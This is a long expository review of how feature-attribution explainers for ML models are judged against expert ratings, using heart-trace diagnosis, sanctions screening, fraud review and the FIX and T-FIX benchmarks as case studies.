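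The conflict affects the best result for this condition. The Gaussian process scored 60, and the next best method scored 45. But 27 of the Gaussian process's points came from ranking R′ in V6, a listed feature, second. Without them it would have scored 33, the same as ten other methods. Mehari and colleagues call it the best performer on the textbook features, and a paragraph later they note that it was the only method to rank a non-discriminating feature so high. For right bundle branch block, it ranked the two non-discriminating features third and fourth, which lowered its score because neither is on that condition's list.

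Useless features got onto the list because they measured the height of a wave, while the textbook criterion concerns the shape of the QRS complex. Cardiologists are right to look at the R wave in lead I, but its height is a poor substitute for its shape, since a notched wave need not be taller or shorter than a normal one.

The second check is also doubtful, because a feature with an AUC of 0.5 can still be useful to a model. Suppose a wave is very tall in half the patients, very small in the other half, and of medium height in healthy people. A patient's value would be higher than a healthy person's about half the time, which gives an AUC of 0.5, yet a model with two thresholds could separate the groups perfectly. A feature may also be useful only in combination with others. The Gaussian process may have relied heavily on R′ in V6, in which case ranking it second correctly described the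 model.

A 2023 preprint of the study used the same number of recordings and the same features and lists, but reached different conclusions. In the preprint, the Gaussian process ranked the PR interval second for AV block, and LIME on the deep network ranked it third. For left bundle branch block, LIME ranked one of the non-discriminating features first for the deep network, second for logistic regression, seventh for XGBoost and 22nd for the random forest. The preprint therefore rated LIME clearly below SHAP. In the published version, LIME ranked R′ in V6 below 100th for all four models, and the two explainers were rated about equal.

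Some of these changes don't show in the scores. The Gaussian process scored 60 for left bundle branch block in both versions, but in the preprint it ranked the two non-discriminating features 97th and 117th, so its points there must have come from other features. LIME on the deep network fell from 47 to 2, and 33 of the original 47 points came from the non-discriminating feature it had ranked first. A verdict on an explainer that can change this much between two versions of one study is too unstable to guide a hospital's choice of method.

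### The T wave in left bundle branch block

The high ranking of T-wave shape surprised Mehari and colleagues most. T-wave shape in lead I was among the top five features for 12 of the twenty methods, and T-wave shape in V6 for 10. Only QRS duration was in the top five more often, for 17 methods. Yet the textbook diagnosis uses only the QRS complex, and the paper's abstract describes the T-wave features as "not used by clinicians".

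In lead I, 99% of the healthy people had a single upright T wave, while 96% of the patients had a T wave that was inverted or began with a downward part. A rule based only on this difference would classify about 97% of the recordings correctly.

Cardiologists also know T wave inversion as a feature of left bundle branch block. Surawicz, Childers and colleagues (2009) set out criteria for three American heart organisations in *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*. Their entry for the complete form of the block includes T waves "usually opposite in direction to QRS", so the T wave should point down in the left-sided leads, where the QRS complex points up. LITFL's *Left Bundle Branch Block (LBBB)*, a page in an online ECG library that Mehari and colleagues cite, leaves the T wave out of its diagnostic criteria but describes the inversion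 as expected, because when the lower chambers activate abnormally, they also recover abnormally.

The T wave counted as a surprise partly because of the choice of textbook. If the same rankings had been scored against the American criteria, the list would have included at least some of the T-wave features, and many of the rankings would have scored much higher.

A simulation also supports the view that the signal is real. *A personalized real-time virtual model of whole heart electrophysiology* describes a computer model of a heart in which blocking the left bundle branch inverted the T wave in leads I, aVL, V5 and V6. In real patients, another heart disease that often accompanies the block could cause the inversion, but in the simulation the block alone caused it.

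The models may also have used the T wave as a proxy for QRS duration, since its shape in lead I has a correlation of −0.82 with that duration. Both explanations can be true, because a real consequence of the block can also be a proxy for QRS duration. They differ in how a model would classify an unusual patient, such as one with a wide QRS complex and an upright T wave. We can't tell from the rankings how the models would classify this patient, but the researchers could have found out by changing the T wave in some recordings without changing the QRS complex.

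Explainer error is the least likely reason for the finding as a whole, because the methods work in very different ways and some use only the data, where the T wave plainly differs between the groups. But an explainer could still be wrong about a particular model. All five models were perfectly accurate, and QRS duration alone would have been nearly enough for that. So one model may not have used the T wave at all, while its explainer assigned the T wave importance because it correlates with features the model did use.

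Results differ slightly in studies of neural networks that read the raw trace. In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) applied Integrated Gradients to a network trained on more than two million Brazilian recordings. They compared 200 patients with left bundle branch block and 200 healthy people from Chinese hospitals. In the patients, Integrated Gradients gave most of the weight to the QRS complex and little to the inverted T wave. In the healthy people, a normal T wave counted strongly against the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues conclude that the network used the normal T wave as a sign of health rather than the inverted one as a sign of disease.

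That would fit the cardiology study too, where the models only had to distinguish patients from healthy people. The T wave in lead I was also abnormal in nearly half of the patients with AV block, although the textbook definition of that condition doesn't mention it. An upright T wave may therefore have helped the models recognize a healthy heart, but not identify which disease a patient had.

But the evidence from raw traces also depends on an explainer. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) trained networks to estimate the height of a single wave, so a good explainer should highlight that wave. Integrated Gradients ranked the R peak highest even when the task was to measure the P wave or the T wave. Only saliency, which uses the size of the network's gradient at each point of the trace, ranked the right part first in all six experiments. When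 Wagner and colleagues applied saliency to networks that diagnose left bundle branch block, it ranked the R peak in lead V1 highest. Bender and colleagues' explainer may have understated the T wave, but this result suggests that networks reading raw traces do rely mainly on the QRS complex.

### Why permutation importance scored badly

Mehari and colleagues conclude that permutation importance was consistently the worst of the three explainers. It scored between 10 and 52 for right bundle branch block, and either 0 or 33 for left bundle branch block. The one exception was on XGBoost, where it scored 43 for right bundle branch block and LIME scored 38.

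These low scores may describe the models accurately. If QRS duration, the shape of the T wave and several wave heights can each identify left bundle branch block, a model that uses all of them can still classify every patient correctly when any one of them is shuffled. Each feature then gets an importance of zero, even if the model's output depends on all of them. SHAP and LIME can still distinguish between the features because they measure changes in the output rather than in the number of errors.

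Fisher and colleagues' ratio would not work here. If error means the share of wrong predictions, a perfect model has an error of zero, and the ratio is undefined when the error after shuffling is also zero. The test set was also small, with roughly a tenth of the 1,072 recordings, so a feature could show any importance only if shuffling it made a model misclassify at least one of about 107 people.

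The published rankings strongly suggest that ties affected the results. For left bundle branch block, permutation importance ranked the height of R in lead I 56th for all four models in all five runs. Four very different models are unlikely to agree so precisely about an unimportant feature. More likely, most features tied at zero and the software left them in the order of the columns in the data table. In that case, some of the top-five scores depended on column order. Ties might also explain why permutation importance on the deep network ranked a non-discriminating feature first for right bundle branch block.

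The results for AV block fit this explanation. No other feature had a correlation of 0.7 or more with the PR interval, so the models had no substitute for it, and permutation importance ranked it first every time. The method seems to work when one feature is indispensable and to fail when several are interchangeable.

Permutation importance is still not a good choice for the bundle branch blocks. It measures how much each feature adds to accuracy, and here each adds nothing, so the features are tied and their order is arbitrary. A doctor who read the top five would be misled, even though the method doesn't describe the model incorrectly.

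### Four classes instead of two

Cardiologists have to pick the right condition from a long list, which is harder than telling a single disease from health. Aston, Mehari and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, therefore trained models on 500 recordings from each of four groups, healthy people and patients with each of the three conditions. They used 16 of the methods to rank the features that separate each group from the other three. The textbook lists stayed the same, but the number of features correlated with the list for left bundle branch block fell from 28 to 17.

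Several verdicts changed:

| Method | Right block, two classes | Right block, four classes | Left block with correlates, two classes | Left block with correlates, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, permutation | 33 | 93 | 40 | 80 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 72 | 47 | 94 | 60 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 80 | 0 | 75 | 7 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 82 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Deep network, LIME | 28 | 47 | 66 | 93 |
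| Chi-squared test (no model) | 87 | 53 | 100 | 60 |
| Random ranking (expected) | 6 | 6 | 36 | 26 |

Permutation importance on the random forest went from one of the worst methods for right bundle branch block to the best, while SHAP and LIME on logistic regression fell from near the top to a score of zero. Eleven methods still ranked the PR interval first for AV block, but SHAP and LIME ranked it 33rd and 36th for the deep network.

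The four-class study didn't put the features on a common scale, and Mehari and colleagues think this is probably why logistic regression and the deep network did so badly on AV block. It may also explain the two models' other low scores. If so, those scores reflected how the researchers had prepared the data, and SHAP and LIME may have accurately described badly trained models.

Scaling can't explain the change for the random forest, because a forest splits each feature at a threshold and gives the same result whatever the units. A more likely reason is that the harder task left fewer features redundant. A wide QRS complex is nearly enough to distinguish right bundle branch block from a healthy heart, but left bundle branch block also widens it. With four classes, the AUC of QRS duration for right bundle branch block fell from 0.99 to 0.77. The forest then needed other features to distinguish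 the two blocks, so shuffling one of them could cause errors that permutation importance would detect.

The conference abstract for the four-class study calls its rankings "quite similar" to those from the two-class study. This is fair for right bundle branch block, where the studies share four of the five features that most often reached the top five, but for left bundle branch block they share none. QRS duration and the shape of the T wave in leads I and V6 dropped out in the four-class study, and the most common feature was the height of the T wave in V1, which 13 of the 16 methods ranked in their top five.

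That is still a T-wave feature, and it fits the American criteria. In left bundle branch block, the QRS complex points down in V1, so the T wave should point up. The recovery of the lower chambers seems to help identify the block even when the alternative is another disease, though the most useful lead depends on which conditions the model has to tell apart. Both studies used the same list of 14 features from the cardiologists for left bundle branch block, but no single list could have matched the most useful features for both tasks.

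## Expert ratings of single decisions in sanctions screening and fraud review

The cardiologists' list for each heart condition was the same for every patient. Ratings of single cases test explanations more precisely. Researchers have collected such ratings for payments that might break financial sanctions and, with a method that takes less work, for online purchases that might be fraudulent.

### What single-case ratings add

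An explainer that gave every case the same ranking could still match a global ranking perfectly. In the diabetes clinic, for instance, it could put glucose first for every patient. Doctors who rated one patient at a time would probably notice the mistake when they reached the 28-year-old with a BMI of 46 and an ordinary glucose reading.

Some explainers come close to giving the same explanation for every decision. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed fraud analysts the six most important of 111 features for each transaction. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. The most common feature from TreeInterpreter, an explainer made for tree-based models, appeared in 45.3%. The fraud model may have relied on LIME's most common feature nearly every time, but a global ranking cannot show whether it did.

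Single-case ratings also reduce the effect of chance, because an unrelated ranking that happens to match the experts on one case will usually miss on the next. But the cases are not independent tests, even if there are several hundred of them. If an explainer has a systematic tendency that matches how the experts rate, its score rises in every case, and the advantage will look highly significant.

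The main drawback of rating single decisions is the amount of work. Rating 19 features for 753 payments, as the sanctions experts did, takes 14,307 judgements, or about 20 hours at five seconds each. Medical studies are usually much smaller. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), six clinicians each looked at 36 patients and chose which of two models' SHAP charts showed the better prediction. The researchers say clinicians' limited time kept the number at six.

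### Sanctions screening

The SancScreen dataset of Jakobs and colleagues contains about a million payments from a real screening system, each labeled with the correct decision to stop it or let it through. Of the 19 features, 14 are yes/no indicators, most of which show whether part of the payment, such as a name or address, matched the company's reference data. The other five are numbers, such as how many countries the payment involved.

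For 753 of the payments, experts rated every feature from −3 (a strong reason to stop the payment) to +3 (a strong reason to let it through), with 0 for uninformative. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part or how closely they agreed, so the best achievable score is unknown.

The experts rated the features in light of the correct decision, not the model's. *UNIREX* (2021), a paper on extracting reasons from language models, notes that this adds noise to comparisons with human reasons. It probably mattered little here because both models were usually right. On a million test payments, the random forest and neural network trained by Jakobs and colleagues both caught all three that needed stopping. The forest wrongly flagged 1.6% of the rest and the network 2.2%.

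The team tested eight explainer configurations, five on the forest and six on the network, with some used on both. Two of them used KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. One filled in absent features with values from the training data, and the other used zeros. Integrated Gradients also started from all zeros.

KernelSHAP with zeros came closest to the experts overall. On the forest, it had the smallest median footrule and Hamming distances and the second-smallest median cosine distance. On the network, it and Integrated Gradients were the two closest methods by all three measures. The gap was widest on Hamming distance, where even the worst explanation of the forest from KernelSHAP with zeros was closer to the experts than the median explanation from KernelSHAP with training data.

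### Why zeros matched the experts

A baseline is the set of values that stands in for absent features. In the clinic it was the average patient. If x is the case being explained and b is the baseline, then with only some features known, SHAP uses

prediction = f(x's values for the known features, b's values for the rest)

When a feature's real value equals its baseline value, adding the feature changes nothing, no matter which features came before it. Its SHAP value is therefore exactly zero. Integrated Gradients has the same property, as its formula in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows:

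importance of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for i on the straight line from b to x

The first factor is zero whenever xᵢ equals bᵢ, even if the model is very sensitive to the feature.

Several of SancScreen's indicators, such as whether the account matched the reference data, are 0 for most payments. An expert who sees no account match will probably rate that indicator 0, since it gives no reason to act. An explainer with an all-zero baseline also returns exactly 0, but only because the indicator's value equals the baseline. Jakobs and colleagues suspect that the baseline was the main cause of the good results, because most of the features are binary.

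A made-up model shows the effect. Suppose it scores how suspicious a payment is as 0.4 × account match + 0.02 × number of internal lists on which the payment's details appear. One payment in ten has an account match, and the average number of lists is 3.1. An explainer has to account for a payment with no account match and three lists. As in the clinic, each SHAP value is the weight times the difference from the baseline:

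| Feature | Likely expert rating | SHAP value, all-zero baseline | SHAP value, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account match | 0 | 0.4 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.4 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.04 |
| Number of lists | 0 | 0.02 × (3 − 0) = 0.06 | 0.02 × (3 − 3.1) = −0.002 |

Both columns describe the model correctly. The absence of an account match makes this payment slightly less suspicious than the average one, and it makes no difference compared with a payment that matched nothing. But the experts' 0 agrees exactly only with the second comparison. Exact agreement matters most under Hamming distance, which counts −0.04 as a mismatch even though it is close to 0.

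Agreement with the experts also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to code the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explains its output for one man with an all-zero baseline. His gender gets a SHAP value of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1, although the model and the man are the same. If the screening company had coded "no match" as 1, explanations with the all-zero baseline would have given importance to all the missing matches and would probably have agreed far less with the experts.

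Zero is a bad baseline for some features. The 2020 article on baselines gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance for this patient. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites the underlying problem that any baseline taken from the range of real inputs can be either a placeholder for a missing value or an ordinary value.

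Zero is defensible for match indicators, though, because it means that nothing matched. The explanation then shows how this payment differs from a clean one, which may be close to the question the experts had in mind. Zero makes much less sense for counts and percentages.

Deletion tests can compare baselines without asking experts. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, used them to compare six kinds of baseline with four explainers on five tabular datasets. No baseline was best in every case, but those that resembled the training data generally did well. Random values from each feature's whole range did badly, as did the record furthest from the one being explained. A constant baseline of zero also did well, but Haug and colleagues had rescaled the continuous features so that zero was their average.

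Jakobs and colleagues didn't run a deletion test, so their results can't show which configuration best predicted how the two models respond to changes. They did state every baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices with results. The SancScreen results support this proposal, since two configurations of the same explainer agreed with the same experts to different degrees.

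### A feature the experts called irrelevant

In a second experiment, Jakobs and colleagues tested the explainers on one feature, Unique Lists, which counts the internal datasets that contained information from the payment. The experts had rated it irrelevant in 96% of cases, so the researchers counted how often each explainer gave it an importance within 0.01 of zero. KernelSHAP with zeros and Integrated Gradients, which had been closest to the experts in the first experiment, were among the worst. Explainers that drew on training data tended to do better.

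The made-up model shows the same reversal. Its number of lists is 3, which is far from zero but close to the average, so the all-zero baseline assigns it 0.06 while the average baseline assigns it −0.002, which is within the tolerance. Something similar probably happened with Unique Lists, which is seldom zero because a payment that reaches screening has usually matched something. The all-zero baseline therefore hurt the explainer on this count, although it had helped on a dozen absent indicators.

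A non-zero value for the number of lists could still be correct. The experts' ratings mean that this feature shouldn't affect the decision, but the models may have used it anyway. There is fairly good evidence that they did, because even the explainers with training-data baselines gave it some importance for many payments. One of these was interventional TreeSHAP, which gives no importance to features the model doesn't use.

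Jakobs and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and suggest training the models to ignore such features. But they also rate an explainer higher the more often it reports zero for them. If the forest used Unique Lists for a payment, an explainer that reported zero for that feature failed to show the fault the researchers wanted to find.

The researchers treat bank matches differently. The experts considered a bank match either uninformative or a reason to stop a payment, but the explainers' values tended to move in the opposite direction from the ratings. The researchers infer that the models had learned to treat a bank match as a reason to let the payment through. The paper therefore counts disagreement with experts against the explainers in the main comparison, but against the models for bank matches. The researchers could have settled both cases by changing the feature in some payments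 and recording whether the predictions changed.

### How fraud analysts scored three explainers

The fraud studies come from a large online retailer whose random forest scores each purchase for risk. The system approves low-risk purchases, declines high-risk ones, and sends most of the rest to human analysts. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked three of these analysts to rate the features from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important) for each "transaction reason", such as a suspicious address.

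This takes much less work than rating every purchase, because one set of ratings covers all purchases flagged for the same reason. But two purchases flagged for a suspicious address get identical ratings, even if the address is the only odd thing about one of them.

Each explanation showed six features. For one purchase, the alignment score is the average rating of those features over the three analysts:

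alignment = Σ (each analyst's rating of each feature shown) ÷ (6 × 3)

If a purchase had several reasons, the researchers used the one with the highest score. They then averaged the scores over all purchases. For fraudulent purchases, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, TreeSHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, and their 90% confidence intervals all overlap. For legitimate purchases, TreeInterpreter scored 1.28, while TreeSHAP and LIME both scored 1.22. The analysts explained that when a purchase is legitimate, all its features matter about equally.

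A score of 2.21 out of 4 is hard to judge because Martin and colleagues don't give the score for six features picked at random, or for the six that the analysts rated highest. The formula also leaves out the order of the six features and whether each counted for or against fraud, so an explainer could score well even if it presented a suspicious address as evidence against fraud.

They also do not report how closely the analysts' ratings agreed. The same three analysts had taken part in the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, where they all judged the same small set of purchases. Their decisions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 when they saw only the purchase details and −0.02 when they also saw the model's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The shared set was too small for exact conclusions, but professionals who disagree this much about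 what to do may also disagree about which features matter.

### Whether aligned explanations improved decisions

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested whether explanations from the same three explainers helped the analysts. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions and could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's normal work. Two of the conditions used fake explanations, one showing random features and the other showing useless ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

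The main measure was dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

dollar regret = losses from wrong decisions ÷ revenue if every decision were correct

Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 counts as a loss of $300, because the retailer refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and risks attracting more fraud. Declining a legitimate purchase of $100 counts as a loss of $80, since many customers pay another way or come back later. Approving that legitimate purchase counts as a gain of $400, which includes the customer's expected future purchases.

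The table adds Martin and colleagues' alignment scores for fraudulent purchases to the results of the experiment:

| What analysts saw | Alignment (0–4) | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | – | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Details and model score | – | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| Both, with TreeInterpreter | 2.21 | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| Both, with TreeSHAP | 2.15 | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
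| Both, with LIME | 2.05 | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| Both, with random features | – | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| Both, with irrelevant features | – | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

The model's score made the analysts much faster. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or any other measure of decision quality, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds. With only about 75 fraudulent purchases in each condition, the study could have missed a small benefit. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the fake ones came last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations.

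Alignment did not predict how useful an explainer was. LIME had the lowest alignment and the highest regret, but none of the differences in regret between explainers was significant, and with three explainers, the same one would come last on both measures a third of the time by chance. The alignment scores are also so close together that this comparison would be a weak test even with far more purchases.

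The fake explanations are better evidence, because they looked much less sensible than the real ones. The analysts noticed, and rated the quality of the information much lower than when they had no explanation. But their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations. If large differences in plausibility don't affect decisions, a difference of 0.16 on a four-point scale is unlikely to affect them.

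Real explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. According to the longer 2022 preprint of the study, analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the purchase and the model's score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME raised confidence the most even though it had the lowest alignment.

Explanations appeared to help more in the earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Analysts were 62% accurate with the purchase details alone, 51% accurate when they also saw the model's score, and 57% to 60% accurate when explanations were added. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, far more than the analysts were used to, and the accuracy measure gave missed frauds and blocked customers equal weight. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed both of these design features,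 and their analysts became more accurate when they saw the model's score.

Alignment may predict how much information about fraud an explanation contains. Martin and colleagues also replaced the analysts with simulated ones, which were random forests trained to detect fraud from the same information. When these had only the model's score and the six features in the explanation, dollar regret was 7.2% with TreeInterpreter, 9.7% with TreeSHAP and 15.2% with LIME, the same order as for alignment. Three methods would fall in that order by chance one time in six. A real link is plausible, however, because experienced analysts know which features reveal fraud, so explanations full of those features should contain more information about it. LIME used only 31 of the 112 features across all its explanations, compared with 89 for TreeSHAP and 104 for TreeInterpreter, and a feature that appears in nearly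 every explanation does little to separate fraudulent purchases from legitimate ones.

But analysts could see the whole purchase. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only if it adds information that the person lacks. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of texts, and finds that the explanations contained almost nothing the participants didn't already have. Unsurprisingly, they hardly helped. On this view, high alignment could even be a disadvantage, because the explanation would point to features the analyst would have checked anyway. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model used the same signals as the analysts.

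Automated systems can also give convincing reasons for bad decisions. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave uncertain cases from simulated payment data to a language-model agent. The agent was 65.0% accurate, compared with 71.7% for a simple cut-off on the classifier's score. In most of their disagreements, the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale each time.

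Agreement with experts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions. The fraud experiment also does not show that the three explainers were unfaithful, since an unhelpful explanation can still be accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether more correct explanations improve people's understanding, and cites studies in which explanations made people rely on a model more, whether or not the model was right.

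## Expert criteria for image, signal and text explanations

The sanctions and fraud experts could rate every feature because each one, such as a matching address, meant something by itself. A single pixel or a single moment in a signal has no such meaning. A two-minute heart trace sampled 500 times a second has 60,000 points, and no cardiologist has a view on how important any one of them is. A ranking of all 60,000 would also be useless for the next patient, whose heartbeats fall at different moments. Words carry more meaning, but a word's importance depends on the text around it.

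Mehari and colleagues avoided this problem by converting each heart trace into 117 measurements, but this lost the notch in the QRS complex that cardiologists look for. The alternative is to describe what experts look for and score explanations against that description. A team mostly at the University of Pennsylvania has built two benchmarks this way. FIX covers groups of pixels, time points or words, and T-FIX covers explanations that language models write in prose.

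### Groups of pixels and words

Surgeons who remove gallbladders talk to each other about organs, each of which covers thousands of pixels in a camera image. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, therefore measure whether a method for dividing up an input produces groups that an expert would recognise. If experts have outlined the organs, a group's alignment is its overlap with the best-matching outline, calculated like the Jaccard similarity of two lists:

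alignment of a group = pixels shared with the outline ÷ pixels in either

Each pixel then gets the average alignment of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The image's score is the average over its pixels.

Suppose an image is a strip of ten pixels, with the gallbladder in the first four and the liver in the other six. A method that puts the border one pixel too far into the liver returns two groups of five. Their alignments are 4/5 and 5/6, so the strip scores 0.82. Ten groups of one pixel each would score only 0.20, because each pixel covers a quarter of the gallbladder or a sixth of the liver. One group containing the whole strip would score 0.60, the liver's share of the strip.

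Only two of the six FIX tasks have outlines, and for one of them, chest X-rays, a computer model drew the outlines. For the other four, the team worked with experts on a formula for scoring groups. In maps of the matter in the universe, for example, a group scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only voids.

| Task | What experts look for | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best other method |
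|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | Organs | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays | Anatomical structures | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Maps of matter | Clusters and voids | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Supernovae | Straight-line trends in brightness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Politeness | Polite and rude words | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | Emotionally related words | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that popular explanation methods align poorly with expert knowledge. Most of the scores are low, though they can't be compared across tasks because the formulas differ. But most of the methods tested only divide the input into pieces, for instance by merging similar neighbouring pixels, and never use the predictions of a model trained for the task. The finding therefore concerns the pieces that explanations are made of, and doesn't show whether an explainer gives the most importance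 to the right ones.

Some of the results also follow from the formulas. On the surgical images, treating the whole picture as one group scored best, though it would not help a surgeon. Its score was 0.46 because the largest structure fills about 46% of the average picture.

Single words did best on both text tasks, which seems to contradict the idea that they are too small to be useful, but the politeness formula favours them. It scores a group by the average similarity of its words to the category that fits the group best, such as gratitude or apology. Splitting the group into single words means each word is compared with its own best category, so the average can rise but never fall.

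### Scoring a written explanation

A language model can explain its answer in a paragraph, which has no pixel groups to compare. To score such paragraphs, *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists expert criteria for seven tasks. Five come from FIX, and the other two are predicting cardiac arrest and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The number of criteria ranges from 6 for the maps of matter to 19 for politeness.

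The benchmark appeared in November 2025, and the team revised it in 2026. It now scores an explanation in five steps:

1. Split the explanation into claims, each stating one fact that makes sense by itself.
2. Drop claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction.
3. Group the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. Rate how well each group meets its criterion, as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
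5. Average the ratings.

A language model carries out the first four steps. It was GPT-4o in the first version and is GPT-5-mini in the revision.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis and writes that the patient is 72 and is probably developing pneumonia, with a temperature of 38.6°C, a heart rate of 104, and raised lactate and blood glucose. Three of the nine criteria on the sepsis list apply here: an age of 65 or more, a lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L, and at least two signs of inflammation from a standard set called SIRS. That set includes a temperature above 38°C and a heart rate above 90.

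| Claim | Criterion | Rated singly | Rated in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 72 | 65 or older | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 38.6°C | Two SIRS signs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heart rate 104 | Two SIRS signs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Raised lactate | At least 2 mmol/L | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raised glucose | None | 0 | 0 |
| Probably pneumonia | Dropped as speculation | 0 | 0 |

The first version of T-FIX rated every claim singly and counted dropped claims as 0, which gives 2.5 ÷ 6, or 0.42. The lactate claim gets only half a point because it gives no value. The temperature and the heart rate also get half a point each, since neither is enough to meet the SIRS criterion alone. Experts objected to this, and the team added the grouping step. With the averaging otherwise unchanged, the score becomes 3.5 ÷ 6, or 0.58. (The example ignores two other criteria that also involve heart rate.)

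Giving half points to claims that partly match an expert criterion can reward bad reasoning. According to Havaldar and colleagues, the claim that a patient is at risk because they are 37 may count as a partial match. The claim is about age, as the criterion is, but it implies that being fairly young is a danger.

### How accurate the scoring is

To check the scoring, six annotators reviewed 35 explanations, five for each task, with two annotators per explanation. They gave each language model output 1 if it was right, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if wrong. The average was 0.94 for splitting explanations into claims, 0.87 for dropping claims and 0.92 for rating alignment. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, was 0.72 for splitting but only about 0.40 for the other two steps.

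A kappa of 0.40 is less bad than it looks when nearly all the outputs are acceptable. If two annotators each accept 90% of the outputs, they will agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.40 means that they agree on about 89%. But when one rejects an output, the other rejects it less than half the time, so although the annotators found few mistakes, they often disagreed about which outputs were mistakes.

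They were also doctoral students in machine learning who co-wrote the paper, not doctors or astronomers, although they had met the experts for their tasks several times. The revised paper reports exactly the same accuracy and kappa figures as the first version, which used a different language model and had no grouping step, so the figures probably describe the old procedure.

Domain experts separately reviewed some of the scores and agreed with most of them. They disagreed more about claims that depended on context. The language model gave full marks to the claim that "we" conveyed solidarity in one message, but the experts considered this only partly right because "we" referred to an institution. In the surgery task, they found claims about tissue that wasn't in the picture, although the second step is supposed to remove such claims.

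### Six language models

For the revision, Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models in January 2026. The table covers three of the tasks and a prompt that asked only for an answer and an explanation of three to five sentences. The supernova task has 14 possible answers, and the two medical tasks are yes/no questions.

| Model | Supernova: alignment | Supernova: correct | Cardiac arrest: alignment | Cardiac arrest: correct | Sepsis: alignment | Sepsis: correct |
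|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.85 | 24% | 0.54 | 61% | 0.43 | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 19% | 0.52 | 59% | 0.41 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78 | 8% | 0.68 | 45% | 0.38 | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 4% | 0.53 | 68% | 0.36 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 23% | 0.32 | 41% | 0.51 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 8% | 0.34 | 39% | 0.56 | 59% |

On the other tasks, alignment ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for maps of matter, politeness and emotion, and from 0.54 to 0.76 for surgery.

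High alignment often didn't come with high accuracy. GPT-5-mini had the best-aligned explanations for supernovae but got four out of five answers wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best-aligned explanations for cardiac arrest and was right less than half the time. For sepsis, the model with the lowest alignment was the most accurate and the one with the highest alignment was the least accurate, though the differences in accuracy are small enough to be noise. Havaldar and colleagues compared alignment with accuracy for each task and found mostly weak or statistically insignificant correlations.

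They infer that high-performing language models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. The results show that a good answer doesn't guarantee a well-aligned explanation, but the inference goes further. Few of these models performed well. Half of the sepsis patients were positive cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and answers this close to guesswork can hardly correlate with anything.

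Another problem with the cardiac task is that its labels are based on vital signs, not cardiac arrests. A patient is labeled "yes" if at least three of four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure) soon became abnormal, and only heart rate can be read directly from the heart trace. A model could therefore reason about the trace exactly as a cardiologist would and still get the answer wrong.

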